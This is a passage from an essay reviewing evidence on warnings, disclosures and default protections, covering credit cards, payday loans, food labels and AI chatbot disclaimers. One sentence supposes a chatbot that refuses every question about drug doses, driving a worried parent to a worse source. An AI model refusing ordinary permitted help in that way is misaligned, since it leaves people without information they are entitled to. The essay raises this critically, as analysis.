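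Calling a system advisory can also shift blame onto the people who use it. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false face match. The technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green proposes requiring agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned supervision works. The public would then have to approve.

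Some of the evidence in Green's survey is more encouraging. Staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors, and people sometimes do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. The studies mostly concern risk scores and similar predictions, so they don't establish how well people check a chatbot that they can question in plain language. The official who takes the blame for a bad decision is also usually not the person it harms, whereas a consumer who acts on AI advice may bear both the blame and the harm.

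Porter and colleagues worry that a doctor could become a "liability sink" for AI, which is Elish's idea applied to negligence law. Suppose a system recommends a dose without showing how it arrived at the figure. If the patient is harmed, a lawyer can ask why the doctor trusted the machine or, if the doctor overrode it, why the doctor ignored it. Either way, the doctor is the obvious person to sue. But a doctor is better placed than a patient to notice a wild dose, so some duty to check is reasonable. The "liability sink" is also a prediction about how courts will divide responsibility, and it needs evidence from actual cases.

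### Three gaps in AI disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the older criticism of disclosure to AI. It studies laws that require developers to describe their training data, and finds three fallacies, each of which makes a law fall short of its purpose.

The specification gap arises when a law requires the wrong information for its goal. A California law makes developers say whether their training data includes personal information. But a woman who wants to know whether a model was trained on her medical posts needs a way to search the data for them, and no current policy requires developers to provide one.

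The Californian law requires disclosure but assigns no agency to enforce it. Full disclosure could also expose a developer to copyright claims that cost far more than the penalty for not disclosing, so staying silent may be the rational choice.

Even if companies comply, disclosure works only if readers understand it, have an alternative to switch to, and make choices that push companies in the right direction. Companies can also respond in unhelpful ways. After the US required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies are less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little.

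Shen and colleagues' sesame example describes the blanket disclaimer well, though they are not writing about messages to users. If a company gets in trouble for an error it failed to mention but not for a needless caution, it will put the caution on everything. The specification gap also applies, since a general disclaimer doesn't tell users which answer to doubt.

Their remedy is to write disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can translate them for everyone else. Ben-Shahar thinks good intermediaries replace mandated disclosure and don't need it to do their work. He may be right about toasters, which a reviewer can buy and test, but he is less convincing about training data, because outsiders can rarely tell from a finished model what it was trained on.

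### What it takes for responsibility to move

All this evidence makes it easy to reason that users ignore warnings, and that warnings therefore shift responsibility onto users. The conclusion doesn't follow. An ignored warning may have wasted some attention, which is a burden of a minor kind. Whether the user also ends up answerable for the harm depends on two further premises:

- The checking premise: the user could not reasonably have done the checking that the warning called for.
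- The excuse premise: the law or public opinion excuses the provider because it gave the warning.

Critics need both premises to be true of the same case. If only the excuse premise holds, the result may be fair. Suppose a navigation app warns that a bridge may be closed, and a driver goes past a large "bridge closed" sign and into the river. The driver could easily have checked, and few people would say that the app had shifted its responsibility onto the driver. If only the checking premise holds, the provider still answers for the harm, which is roughly what happened in the Air Canada case.

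The checking premise depends on what "reasonably" means. A check is worth making if its expected saving is greater than its cost. The expected saving is the chance that the answer is wrong, times the chance that the check would reveal the error, times the loss it would prevent. Suppose an office worker's AI assistant is wrong 2% of the time, an error costs £400, and a check catches half of the errors. Each check then saves £4 on average. If a check takes ten minutes and the worker values that time at £3, it is worth making.

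A worker may get 40 answers a day that each carry a warning and take ten minutes to check, and checking them all would take nearly seven hours. This accumulation explains why blame after an accident is so often unfair. An investigator sees one warning and the check that would have prevented the loss, but the worker saw 40 warnings and could not know which one mattered. To judge the worker fairly, the investigator has to consider whether the worker had a sensible policy for choosing what to check.

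The evidence for the checking premise is incomplete. Green shows that officials often supervise badly, but they may supervise well under a different design. Experiments still need to test whether warnings lead people to doubt wrong answers more than right ones, and whether people who receive AI advice decide better than people who don't.

The excuse premise requires that the company owe less because of its disclaimer, so the right comparison is with what it would have owed if it had said nothing. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) reports that US rules make pilots legally responsible for a plane even while software is flying it. That burden comes from the pilots' role, not from a warning. Similarly, an AI company might escape liability because the victim can't prove what caused the harm, in which case the disclaimer changed nothing.

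Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe one way a disclosure can itself excuse a business. American courts may refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term if the contract was also made unfairly, for example by hiding the term from the customer. A business with a signed, legally correct disclosure form can answer that it hid nothing, even if the customer never read the form. Willis wants to remove this defence, and on this point Ben-Shahar and Schneider agree that disclosure alone should have no legal consequences. Whether AI disclaimers already provide such a defence depends on court rulings and regulators' decisions.

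Public opinion can excuse a provider that the law still holds responsible. After an arrest involving face recognition, Detroit's police chief said the investigation had failed, not the face recognition, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. This shows that the people closest to the system were blamed, but not who compensated the man police arrested.

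## The case for systems that act by default

Critics of advisory-only systems ask who is responsible when a user misses an error. Advocates of automatic protection would rather not rely on the user to catch it. They argue that a provider that knows about a danger and can remove or block it should do so before asking anyone to watch out for it.

### Remove, guard, then warn

*The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2010) applies safety engineers' standard ranking of remedies to consumer products. A manufacturer should first try to design a hazard out of the product. If it can't, it should add a guard that keeps people away from the hazard. Warnings come last, for whatever danger remains. One example is an outdoor turkey fryer, a large pot of hot oil on a three-legged stand. The fryer tips over easily, and its manual tells owners to keep children and pets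 away. A fourth leg or a ring around the base would make it steadier, whether or not owners read the manual.

Warnings rank last because they work only on people who notice, understand and obey them. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute, makes the same point with five levels. The top three need little action from workers: eliminating a hazard, substituting something safer, and adding engineering controls such as barriers. Work rules and protective equipment rank lower because they need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors.

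The EU's AI Act contains a similar ranking. In the European Commission's published text, Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control the remaining risks where appropriate, and give information to deployers, the organisations that use the system. These duties will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

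Suppose a chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous drug doses. Its developer could have it take doses from a checked database instead of making them up, add a filter that blocks any dose above the listed maximum, or add a line telling users to ask a pharmacist. A developer that adds only the line has chosen the least reliable of these remedies.

However, the ranking favors advisory-only systems for one hazard. A system that can't send money can't send it to the wrong account, and removing a danger completely ranks highest. For other dangers, such as a scammer on the phone, the ranking supports automatic action.

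*Navigating the "Safety Hierarchy"* (In Compliance Magazine) calls the ranking "simplistic and obvious", and notes that plaintiffs' experts often use it in court to argue that a manufacturer should have made a safer design. Laughery and Wogalter agree that applying it can be hard. Most front car seats recline almost flat, which is dangerous in a moving car because the seat belt no longer holds the passenger properly. Manufacturers warn about this danger in the manual, but most people don't know about it. A seat that couldn't recline so far would remove the danger, but it would also keep a tired driver from napping in a parked car. A guard could avoid this trade-off by preventing the car from moving while the seat is flat. So designers should check whether a guard would preserve a feature users value before settling for a warning.

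### Automatic enrolment

A default is the mildest way for a system to act, because the user can still choose something else. The best-known evidence that defaults work comes from 401(k)s, the American workplace retirement plans. Employees traditionally had to sign up, but under automatic enrolment the employer signs them up and they can opt out.

In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied one large company that began enrolling employees in its 401(k) plan automatically. Fifteen months after the change, participation was 48 percentage points higher among new employees and 11 points higher overall, as Choi, Laibson and colleagues report in *For Better or for Worse* (2004). In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), Willis cites another study in which participation among new hires nearly doubled, to over 85%.

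Participation figures measure how many people have joined a plan, not how much they end up saving. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant savings rate that would have produced the balance remaining after any withdrawals made on leaving the job.

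On average, the automatic policies raised saving by 0.6% of income. An estimate based on first-year contributions, without accounting for withdrawals, would have been 2.6%. For someone earning $50,000, the two estimates amount to $300 and $1,300 a year.

Much of the gap closed because employees who weren't enrolled automatically later raised their own contributions. Many people also changed jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and employees who left cashed out 42% of their balances. Automatic increases did less than expected because many people refused them. In a wider sample of 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted their first increase.

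The estimate comes from only nine firms, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample could give a substantially different figure. It also assumes that people who leave will behave the same way in their next job, under a similar plan. But other data show similar losses. In one set of more than two million participants, 40% of departing workers cashed out everything.

The benefit of automatic protection by AI could be overstated in the same way. If a bank's system blocks a payment to a fraudster today and the customer sends the money by another route tomorrow, the bank will count the block as a success even though the customer still lost the money.

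### Objections to acting by default

Automatic systems sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong. The hypothetical phone system discussed earlier flags 90 scam calls and 999 genuine ones. If it hangs up on all of them, it stops 90 scams, whereas warnings stop about 14 because users have learned to distrust them. Hanging up therefore stops 76 more scams but drops 999 genuine calls, or about 13 for each extra scam stopped. That is worthwhile if a scam costs hundreds of pounds and genuine callers can ring back, but it may not be if the dropped calls include one from a hospital offering a transplant.

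An intervention can also create a new hazard. The US and other countries banned hairspray propellants that damaged the ozone layer, and Laughery and Wogalter report that the bans made the sprays more hazardous to use. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every question about drug doses might send a worried parent to a worse source. The usual reply is that a system should block narrowly, and only where the detector is reliable.

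Another objection is that people lose skills they no longer practise. A customer whose phone has hung up on scammers for years may be an easy target for a scammer who writes a letter. How much this matters depends on whether she will need the skill. Most people can't test milk for bacteria, and this does them no harm as long as dairies pasteurise it. The objection is more serious for protection that works only most of the time, because users have little practice at handling the cases it misses. A short explanation after each intervention could preserve some of the skill.

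Defaults also apply one rule to people with different aims. Willis notes that joining a retirement plan isn't the best choice for some low-paid employees. They can opt out, but Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, explain why the people who should opt out may not be the ones who do. Opting out often takes one click, but deciding whether to do it can require forecasting a lifetime's income and needs. People who haven't done that work may click anyway. About 60% of employees left the traditional default of saving nothing, and a similar share left a default of saving 3% of pay, in many cases without the information they needed.

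### When providers work against the default

Providers may also choose defaults that suit themselves. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point out that businesses can make their preferred settings hard to change. If a law imposes a default that a business dislikes, the business has an incentive to make that default easy to change, and Willis shows how American banks responded to such a law.

Banks let customers spend more than their accounts held and charged them a fee each time. In a 2006 sample, the median card payment that triggered a fee was about $20 and the median fee was $27. For a customer who repaid within a week, that fee was equivalent to interest of over 7,000% a year. The 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid over 90% of all overdraft fees.

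In 2010, new federal rules barred banks from charging for overdrafts on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments unless the customer had agreed. If customers did nothing, the bank would decline the payment without a fee.

Banks that wanted the revenue sought that agreement aggressively. They mailed stamped reply cards, stationed staff beside cash machines and phoned frequent overdrafters at home. Some kept customers out of online banking until they clicked yes or no. In one survey, almost half of those who had agreed said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Sixty percent said one reason was to avoid a fee for declined card payments, though no such fee existed.

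Within a few months, 53% of the customers at one large bank who had overdrawn ten or more times a year had left the default, compared with 21% of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times. Regulators had designed the rule mainly to protect frequent overdrafters, but these customers were the most likely to give up that protection. Some didn't realise they had given it up. In a 2012 survey, over half of the people who had recently paid an overdraft fee didn't believe they had agreed to the service.

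Willis concludes that protective defaults fail when a motivated business opposes them and has access to the consumer, the decision is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. Retirement plans avoid business opposition because employers and plan providers generally benefit when more people join.

Sarin (2019), in *Making Consumer Finance Work*, uses a decade of data from every US bank and zip code and finds that the overdraft rule made consumers better off. This is compatible with Willis's main complaint, that the default did little for the people who most needed it, because many others stayed in it. One estimate Willis cites is that banks' overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%. Banks still collected $31.6 billion in 2011, so even a 10% fall would have saved customers about $3.5 billion a year.

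Willis and Sarin disagree more sharply about the remedy. Willis thinks protective defaults need to be backed by direct regulation of what businesses may do. Sarin opposes bans on expensive overdrafts and prefers a text message warning customers when they are about to incur a fee.

Whether a default protection in an AI product stays on depends largely on who profits when users switch it off. A bank that must reimburse fraud victims has good reason to keep its customers' scam blocking on, but a company that earns more the longer people chat has little reason to defend a default limit on late-night use.

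### Designs between warning and acting

A product can combine advice with a small amount of action, such as a delay. Android, for example, makes some people wait 30 seconds before using a financial app during a suspicious call. Waiting helps only if something changes in the meantime. The caller's pressure may fade, or the user may ring a relative, though that takes longer than 30 seconds. The user still has to reconsider, and loses time whenever the payment was genuine. Designers also have to decide whether a delayed payment that the user forgets about should go through, possibly to a fraudster, or lapse, possibly leaving the rent unpaid.

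For rare and dangerous acts, such as deleting a company's customer records, an AI agent could ask for a second confirmation. Clicking "yes" twice adds little protection, because someone who didn't read the first question may not read the second. Laughery and Wogalter describe a better safeguard, a factory press whose operator must hold down two switches at once, one with each hand, so neither hand can be under the piston. The software equivalent would be a confirmation that is hard to give without noticing the danger, such as typing the number of records the agent is about to delete. The user must still judge whether the deletion is right, and will do that less carefully if the agent asks every hour.

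A block with an override leaves less to users because it protects them even if they notice nothing. They only have to recognise a mistaken block and work out how to override it. But a fraudster who can persuade a customer to ignore a warning may also persuade her to use the override. NIOSH recommends controls that users can't interfere with, which would rule out an override. A compromise is to let someone else decide, as with prescription drugs, which patients can get only if a doctor agrees. This is safer against manipulation, but the user has to find that person, persuade them and wait.

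The last option is to notify a person the user chose in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such feature, launched in May 2026. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the system detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they also see signs of serious danger, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but no chat details. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect exactly what the user is going through.

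This design lets people decide in advance, while they are calm, what should happen when they are distressed. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her support groups for suicidal thoughts had wanted something like it. The contact takes on part of the burden, because they have to check on the person while knowing little about what is wrong.

But by default the feature notifies nobody, because the user has to set it up first. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither the reporter nor her editor had been told about it, and neither had a colleague who created a new account. When the reporter asked about it in voice mode, where it isn't available, the chatbot at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. People seriously considering suicide commonly believe they are a burden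 on others, and Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot's prompt could overcome that belief.

OpenAI can't enrol people automatically as an employer can, because it doesn't know whom they trust. It could ask every new user to name someone, as doctors' offices ask for an emergency contact. Users would still have to choose a person, but they wouldn't have to find the feature during a crisis.

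## When disclosures to consumers change behaviour

Automatic protection overrides people's choices and sometimes blocks the wrong thing, so it is hard to justify when a well-placed message would work nearly as well. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think such messages usually fail. Studies of loans, food and restaurants have found more mixed results.

### A fee limit and a disclosure in the same law

The most useful comparison comes from American credit cards. The 2009 CARD Act limited some of the fees banks could charge and separately made them print a repayment disclosure on monthly statements. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) estimated how much each part saved cardholders.

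Under the fee rules, a bank could charge a customer for going over the credit limit only if the customer had agreed to such fees beforehand, and the fee couldn't exceed the amount overspent. The law also capped most late fees at $25, or $35 if one of the customer's previous six payments had been late.

The disclosure gave the time and total cost of clearing the balance with minimum payments, and the monthly payment and total cost of clearing it in 36 months.

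The law didn't apply to small business cards, which otherwise work much like consumer cards. The owner guarantees the debt personally, and the bank checks the owner's credit score. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used business cards to estimate what would have happened to consumer cards without the law. For example, if fees fell by six points on consumer cards and one point on business cards, they would attribute a five-point drop to the law. The data covered 160 million accounts at eight large banks.

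| | Fee limits | Repayment disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour or charges | Fees fell by 1.6% of balances a year | The share of accounts paying at about the 36-month rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3% |
| Saving per account | $22.58 a year on average, and $57.69 for customers with low credit scores | About $24 a year for each account that switched |
| Saving across the US | $11.9 billion a year | At most $57 million a year |

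By these estimates, the fee limits saved over 200 times as much as the disclosure.

The $57 million is meant as an upper limit, because it assumes that everyone who switched to the 36-month payment would otherwise have paid nothing. But it counts only one month's interest on each extra payment. A customer who paid extra every month, and didn't borrow the money back, would save roughly six times as much in the first year. Even then, the fee limits would have saved more than thirty times as much as the disclosure.

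The estimate for the fee limits is also uncertain. Banks could have made up for lost fees by charging more interest. The best estimate is that they recovered nothing this way, but the data can't rule out that they recovered up to 61% of the fees lost on customers with low credit scores. If they had recovered that share across all customers, the saving would fall to about $4.6 billion, which is still about 80 times the upper estimate of what the disclosure saved. The data also end about two years after the main rules took effect, too soon to show whether banks later introduced new fees.

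Many customers probably never saw the disclosure, since people who banked online often had to open a PDF of their statement to find it. Others didn't need it, because the median account was already on course to clear its balance in 15 months and about 30% of customers paid in full each month. Customers who could afford only the minimum payment couldn't act on the disclosure even if they read it. The fee limits, by contrast, helped customers without requiring them to do anything. Customers paid late about as often as before but were charged less for it.

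The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two parts of the law dealt with different costs. Congress could have required prominent disclosure of the fees instead of limiting them. The data don't show how well that would have worked, but there is some reason to doubt it. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a fee limit lowers the total cost of a card only if competition is imperfect and customers partly overlook the fee. Otherwise, banks would raise another price to match. So the limits worked on fees that customers weren't paying much attention to, and such fees are also hard to reduce with a notice.

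Like the overdraft rule that banks worked hard to get around, the rule on over-limit fees allowed a fee only if the customer had agreed to it. But over-limit fees almost disappeared, and banks mostly let the purchases go through without charging a fee. This may be because the law also limited the size and number of these fees, which left banks less revenue to defend.

### Payday loans priced in dollars

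Some disclosures are more effective at changing behaviour. A payday loan is a small advance due on the borrower's next payday, usually with a fee of $15 to $17 per $100. Borrowers who can't repay often renew the loan and pay the fee again. In 2008, Bertrand and Morse ran a trial in 77 stores of a large American lender to test whether clearer information would reduce this borrowing (*Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, 2009).

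Staff normally handed over the cash in an envelope. During the trial, some borrowers got the ordinary envelope, and others got one with a message on it:

- Annual rates: a typical payday loan costs 443% a year, compared with 16% for a credit card, 18% for a car loan and 10% for a subprime mortgage.
- Dollars: borrowing $300 costs $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, compared with $2.50 and $15 on a credit card.
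- Renewals: a chart showed how many times people typically renew a loan before paying it off.

Each store used one type of envelope a day, in a random order. Some envelopes also contained a savings planner with a magnet for the fridge.

Over roughly the next four months, borrowers who had received the ordinary envelope took out a loan in 54% of their pay periods. The dollar message lowered that figure by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11%. It also cut the average amount borrowed per pay period by $55, from $235. The savings planner had no effect.

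A follow-up phone survey suggests why the dollar message helped. Lenders already had to disclose the annual rate, but about half of the 185 people surveyed said they didn't know it. Most of those who estimated the cost of borrowing $300 for three months gave the fee for a single pay period, so they knew the fee but hadn't added it up over the full three months. Borrowers without a college education responded more strongly to the messages, which is encouraging because critics of disclosure worry that it mainly helps the educated.

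Only about one in five borrowers agreed to take part in the trial. The records came from a single lender, so some people may have borrowed elsewhere instead. The effect was just as large where the lender had few or no nearby competitors, but that check involved only a few hundred people. The differences between the three messages were too uncertain to prove that giving costs in dollars works better than giving annual rates.

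Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) raises the more serious objection that the trial held the lender's behaviour fixed. This lender had agreed to cooperate, but one that had to use the envelopes permanently could train its staff to explain the message away, much as banks talked customers into paying for overdrafts. Even in the trial, borrowers who saw the dollar message still took out loans in about 48% of their pay periods. Bertrand and Morse say they are "agnostic" about whether better disclosure is enough to fix payday borrowing, but point out that it costs very little.

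### Calories on menus

Calorie labels have a smaller effect, but the evidence for it is stronger. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, which assesses medical and public health research. Its main estimate, which combines 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants, is that labels cut the calories people select by 1.8%. For a 600-calorie meal, that is 11 fewer calories, with a plausible range of 6 to 15. The reviewers rate this evidence as high certainty.

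They also estimate that people would eat 35 fewer calories, but that figure is much less certain because it comes from only eight studies, most of them short and in laboratories.

Eleven calories makes little difference to one diner, but the reviewers think the effect could matter across a population. Most of the studies involved better-off people, so the effect on poorer customers is unclear. The main searches ended in August 2021, and an expert commenting for the Science Media Centre (2025) notes that the review omits several recent studies. The review also didn't examine whether labels lead restaurants to change their recipes, which could benefit diners even when they order the same dish as before.

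### Chile's warning labels

That kind of change can be large, as it was in Chile. Since June 2016, Chile has required many packaged foods to carry a black octagon on the front, with words such as "high in sugar", for each limit they exceed on sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. The government tightened the limits in 2018 and 2019. The same law restricts advertising of labelled products and bans their sale in schools.

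Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024), in *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, compared the food purchases of 2,844 Chilean households with what they projected the households would have bought if earlier trends had continued. In the year after the limits first tightened, households bought 20.2% less sugar and 8.3% fewer calories than projected. The calorie reduction, about 36 per person per day, was similar in richer and poorer households.

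Some of these results changed when the researchers based the projection on a shorter period. They also couldn't separate the effect of the labels from the effects of the advertising and school bans.

Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, used different data, the purchases of about 524,000 regular Walmart customers in Chile. Sugar per dollar spent fell by 9%, and calories by 6%. To separate the customers' response from the manufacturers', the researchers recalculated the totals as if every product had kept its 2016 recipe. Part of the fall remained, which came from customers choosing different products, and the rest came from new recipes.

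Customers switched within a type of food, for instance by buying a different cereal rather than replacing cereal with eggs. After the law took effect, sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled ones. For soft drinks, the difference was only about 10%.

Barahona and colleagues think the labels mattered more where people had been mistaken. They surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time. People's estimates of the sugar in soft drinks correlated closely with the true amounts (0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation). For calories in cereal, the correlation was only 0.23. People therefore learned more from a label on a cereal they had thought healthy than from one on a soft drink they already knew was sugary. The labels' effects may also have differed for other reasons, such as how easy it is to find a similar cereal with less sugar.

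The design also had a weakness, because Chile used one set of limits for all solid foods and another for all liquids. As a result, types of food that made up 59% of spending had labels on virtually every product or on virtually none. If all biscuits have a sugar label, a shopper can't use the label to choose between them.

Manufacturers changed what they sold. In *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025) found that the share of best-selling products exceeding at least one of the law's final, strictest limits fell from 70.8% before the law to 52.5% by 2020. The share of breakfast cereals that were high in sugar fell by 40 percentage points, while the share of sweets hardly changed. The improvement grew as the limits became stricter. The study compared the products on sale at different times, so it can't prove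 that the law caused the change. Some of the change may also reflect new products replacing old ones.

The cost of changing a recipe seems to explain much of the variation. Barahona and colleagues report that manufacturers reformulated virtually all the yogurts that exceeded the first sugar limit, but only 5% of the cookies. Yogurt makers can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener that tastes similar. Sugar also gives cookies bulk, and they may crumble without it.

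### How a label protects people who ignore it

Suppose a company sells a million pots of yogurt a year at a profit of 20p each. A warning label would put off 10% of its customers and so cost it £20,000 a year. If a recipe with less sugar costs an extra £15,000 a year, the company will use it to avoid the label. Every customer then gets less sugar, including the 90% who would have bought the yogurt despite the label.

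If the new recipe costs £50,000, the company will keep the old one and accept the label. The label then protects only the customers who respond to it.

This kind of protection works only if the disclosure changes when the product improves, the seller cares how someone will react to it, and improving the product costs less than that reaction would. Customers who never read the label also benefit, because the company sells everyone the same yogurt.

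Disclosure can change companies' behaviour without a reaction from customers. In the essay for The Regulatory Review that described water utilities cutting their violations, Ginger Zhe Jin gives another example from American pollution law. After a 1986 law required companies to report their toxic pollution, some large ones promised cuts of up to 90% before the first reports appeared. These were only promises, but they show that the companies expected the reports to embarrass them.

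Disclosure can also make a company measure something it had ignored. Jin writes that rollover ratings for SUVs led manufacturers to quantify the risk and adopt industry standards to reduce it. Eric Orts, also in The Regulatory Review, suggests that reporting on greenhouse gases may prompt a similar review inside companies.

Sellers may do whatever improves the disclosure, whether or not it helps anyone. In Chile, many recipes ended up just below a limit. A product that drops from slightly above the limit to slightly below it loses its label, although its sugar content has barely changed. Replacing sugar with sweetener also removes the label, but that doesn't show how much people's health improves.

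### Disclosures that nobody reads, or that backfire

Software licences are a form of disclosure that few consumers read. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Some economists had hoped that a small group of careful readers would protect everyone else, because companies would offer fair terms to keep those readers as customers. This is the same mechanism as in the yogurt example, but far too few people read the terms for it to work. If the yogurt company lost two customers in every 1,000 instead of 100, it would lose only £400 a year. A software company facing a loss that small has little reason to rewrite its licence.

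Disclosure can also make sellers behave worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some participants had to estimate how much money a jar of coins held after a brief look from a distance. Others could study the jar closely and advise them. Advisers tended to suggest higher values when they earned more for higher estimates, and their suggestions rose further when they also had to disclose this conflict of interest.

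The people receiving the advice discounted it, but not enough to cancel out the extra exaggeration, and they had no way to tell how much to subtract. Advisers may have felt that a warning made it fair to exaggerate, or they may have raised their suggestions because they expected them to be discounted. This was a laboratory game with small stakes, and a professional who depends on repeat business might behave better. Still, it shows that judging a disclosure requires looking at how advisers respond to it, as well as how its readers do.

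### The dispute over restaurant grades

For years, the standard example of a successful disclosure was the hygiene grade in a restaurant window. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards in 1998, giving each restaurant an A, B or C based on its latest inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), an earlier study by Jin and Phillip Leslie, found that inspection scores rose, customers paid attention to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

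In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the fall in illness with more data and better methods, and found that the evidence didn't support attributing it to the grades. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so illness there was already unusually high. When the outbreak faded, nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit, which suggests that the grades weren't the cause.

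This removes the best evidence that the grades made people safer, though it doesn't prove that they are useless. Higher inspection scores can't replace that evidence, because inspectors may become more generous when a low grade can ruin a business. Ben-Shahar and Schneider made a related complaint about San Diego, where most restaurants had an A. Jin replied in The Regulatory Review that scores can also bunch together because kitchens have improved. Both explanations fit the scores, so settling the question requires separate evidence on illness.

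Jin's essay also describes Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants have been able to choose since 2011 whether to publish their grades online. Only 57.6% of inspections led to a published grade, and 48% of the restaurants that didn't publish had an A, so customers couldn't assume that an unpublished grade meant a dirty kitchen. Violations per inspection fell only slightly.

### What the successes have in common

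These cases suggest that it may help if a disclosure is short, arrives when people are making the decision, allows a comparison, and calls for an easy action. A disclosure may also work by leading sellers to improve what they sell.

| Disclosure | Short | At the moment of choice | Allows comparison | Easy to act on | Sellers improve the product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payday loan costs in dollars | Yes | No, it came with the cash | Yes | Only if the borrower can manage without the loan | Not tested | 11% fewer loans |
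| Calorie labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not assessed | 11 fewer calories in a 600-calorie meal |
| Chilean warning labels | Yes | Yes | Only if some similar products have no label | Yes | Yes | 9% less sugar per dollar spent |
| Credit card repayment disclosure | Yes | Yes, for people who open the statement | Yes | Only if the customer has the money | No sign of it | Savings of at most $57 million a year |
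| Software licences | No | Yes | Hardly | No | No | Almost nobody reads them |
| Advisers' conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes | No | No | No, the advice got worse | Less accurate advice |
| Restaurant grades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

Keeping a disclosure short seems to help, but it clearly isn't enough. The credit card and advisers' disclosures were both short, but the first did little and the second backfired.

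It seems that a message can work even after someone has made a decision, if it corrects a mistake they would otherwise repeat. Payday borrowers saw the dollar message only after they had taken out a loan, so it could influence only later loans. Its estimated effect was smaller in the first pay period than in the second, perhaps because people needed time to free up the money.

Comparisons help even when the alternative isn't available. Many payday borrowers couldn't have used a credit card instead, but seeing the card's price helped them understand how expensive their loan was. In Chile, the labels couldn't help consumers choose between similar products when all of them had a label.

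The credit card disclosure was hard to act on for people who were short of money, which helps explain why it did so little for them, but calorie labels show that ease of action doesn't explain everything. Ordering a different dish is very easy, yet diners changed their meals by less than 2%. People may know that a dish is fattening and want it anyway, in which case the label hasn't failed to inform them.

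The payday loan and Chilean cereal cases also suggest that a disclosure should give people information they don't already have. The dollar message corrected a common error about cost, and the cereal labels corrected mistaken beliefs about health. This condition also explains why a disclosure might work at first and then stop being useful.

Of these conditions, only seller improvement can protect people who never notice the disclosure. It accounts for part of the fall in sugar in Chile, but it is missing from the credit card case. Banks had little reason to improve, because they earn interest when customers repay slowly and the required figures would have looked much the same on a competitor's statement. The conditions are better treated as a checklist for designers than as proven causes, because there are only seven cases and any two of them differ in several ways.

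### Which conditions a chatbot's disclaimer meets

Many chatbots display a short, permanent notice such as "This chatbot can make mistakes. Check important information." The notice is on the screen when the user reads the answer, but the user may not act on that answer until days later, in a pharmacy or at a bank.

The disclaimer under a chatbot's answers doesn't meet the other conditions. It is the same under every answer and true of every chatbot, so users can't use it to compare answers or chatbots. The Chilean labels have much the same problem in a category where every product has one.

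"Check important information" is harder to act on than it sounds, because the user has to decide what is important, find a reliable source and understand it. People in the coin experiment had a similar problem. They knew that the advice was suspect but not how far off it was, so they couldn't correct for it properly.

The line may be news to someone using a chatbot for the first time. After that, it adds nothing they haven't already read.

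Most importantly, an advisory-only disclaimer doesn't reward developers for improving their chatbots. Unless a law requires the disclaimer, they can delete it without improving anything, whereas a Chilean yogurt maker can remove its sugar label only by using less sugar.

Under a disclosure rule modelled on Chile's labels, an outside tester could measure how often each chatbot gives dangerous answers about, say, drug doses. Any chatbot above a set limit would have to display a warning on that subject, which would give developers a reason to get below the limit.

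Such a scheme would be harder to run than food labelling. A laboratory can measure the sugar in a yogurt, but a chatbot's error rate depends on which questions the tester asks, and the developer may change the model the following week. If the questions became public, developers could train their models to answer them, which would improve the score much more than the advice. The tester would need to keep the questions secret, replace them often and repeat the test after every major update.

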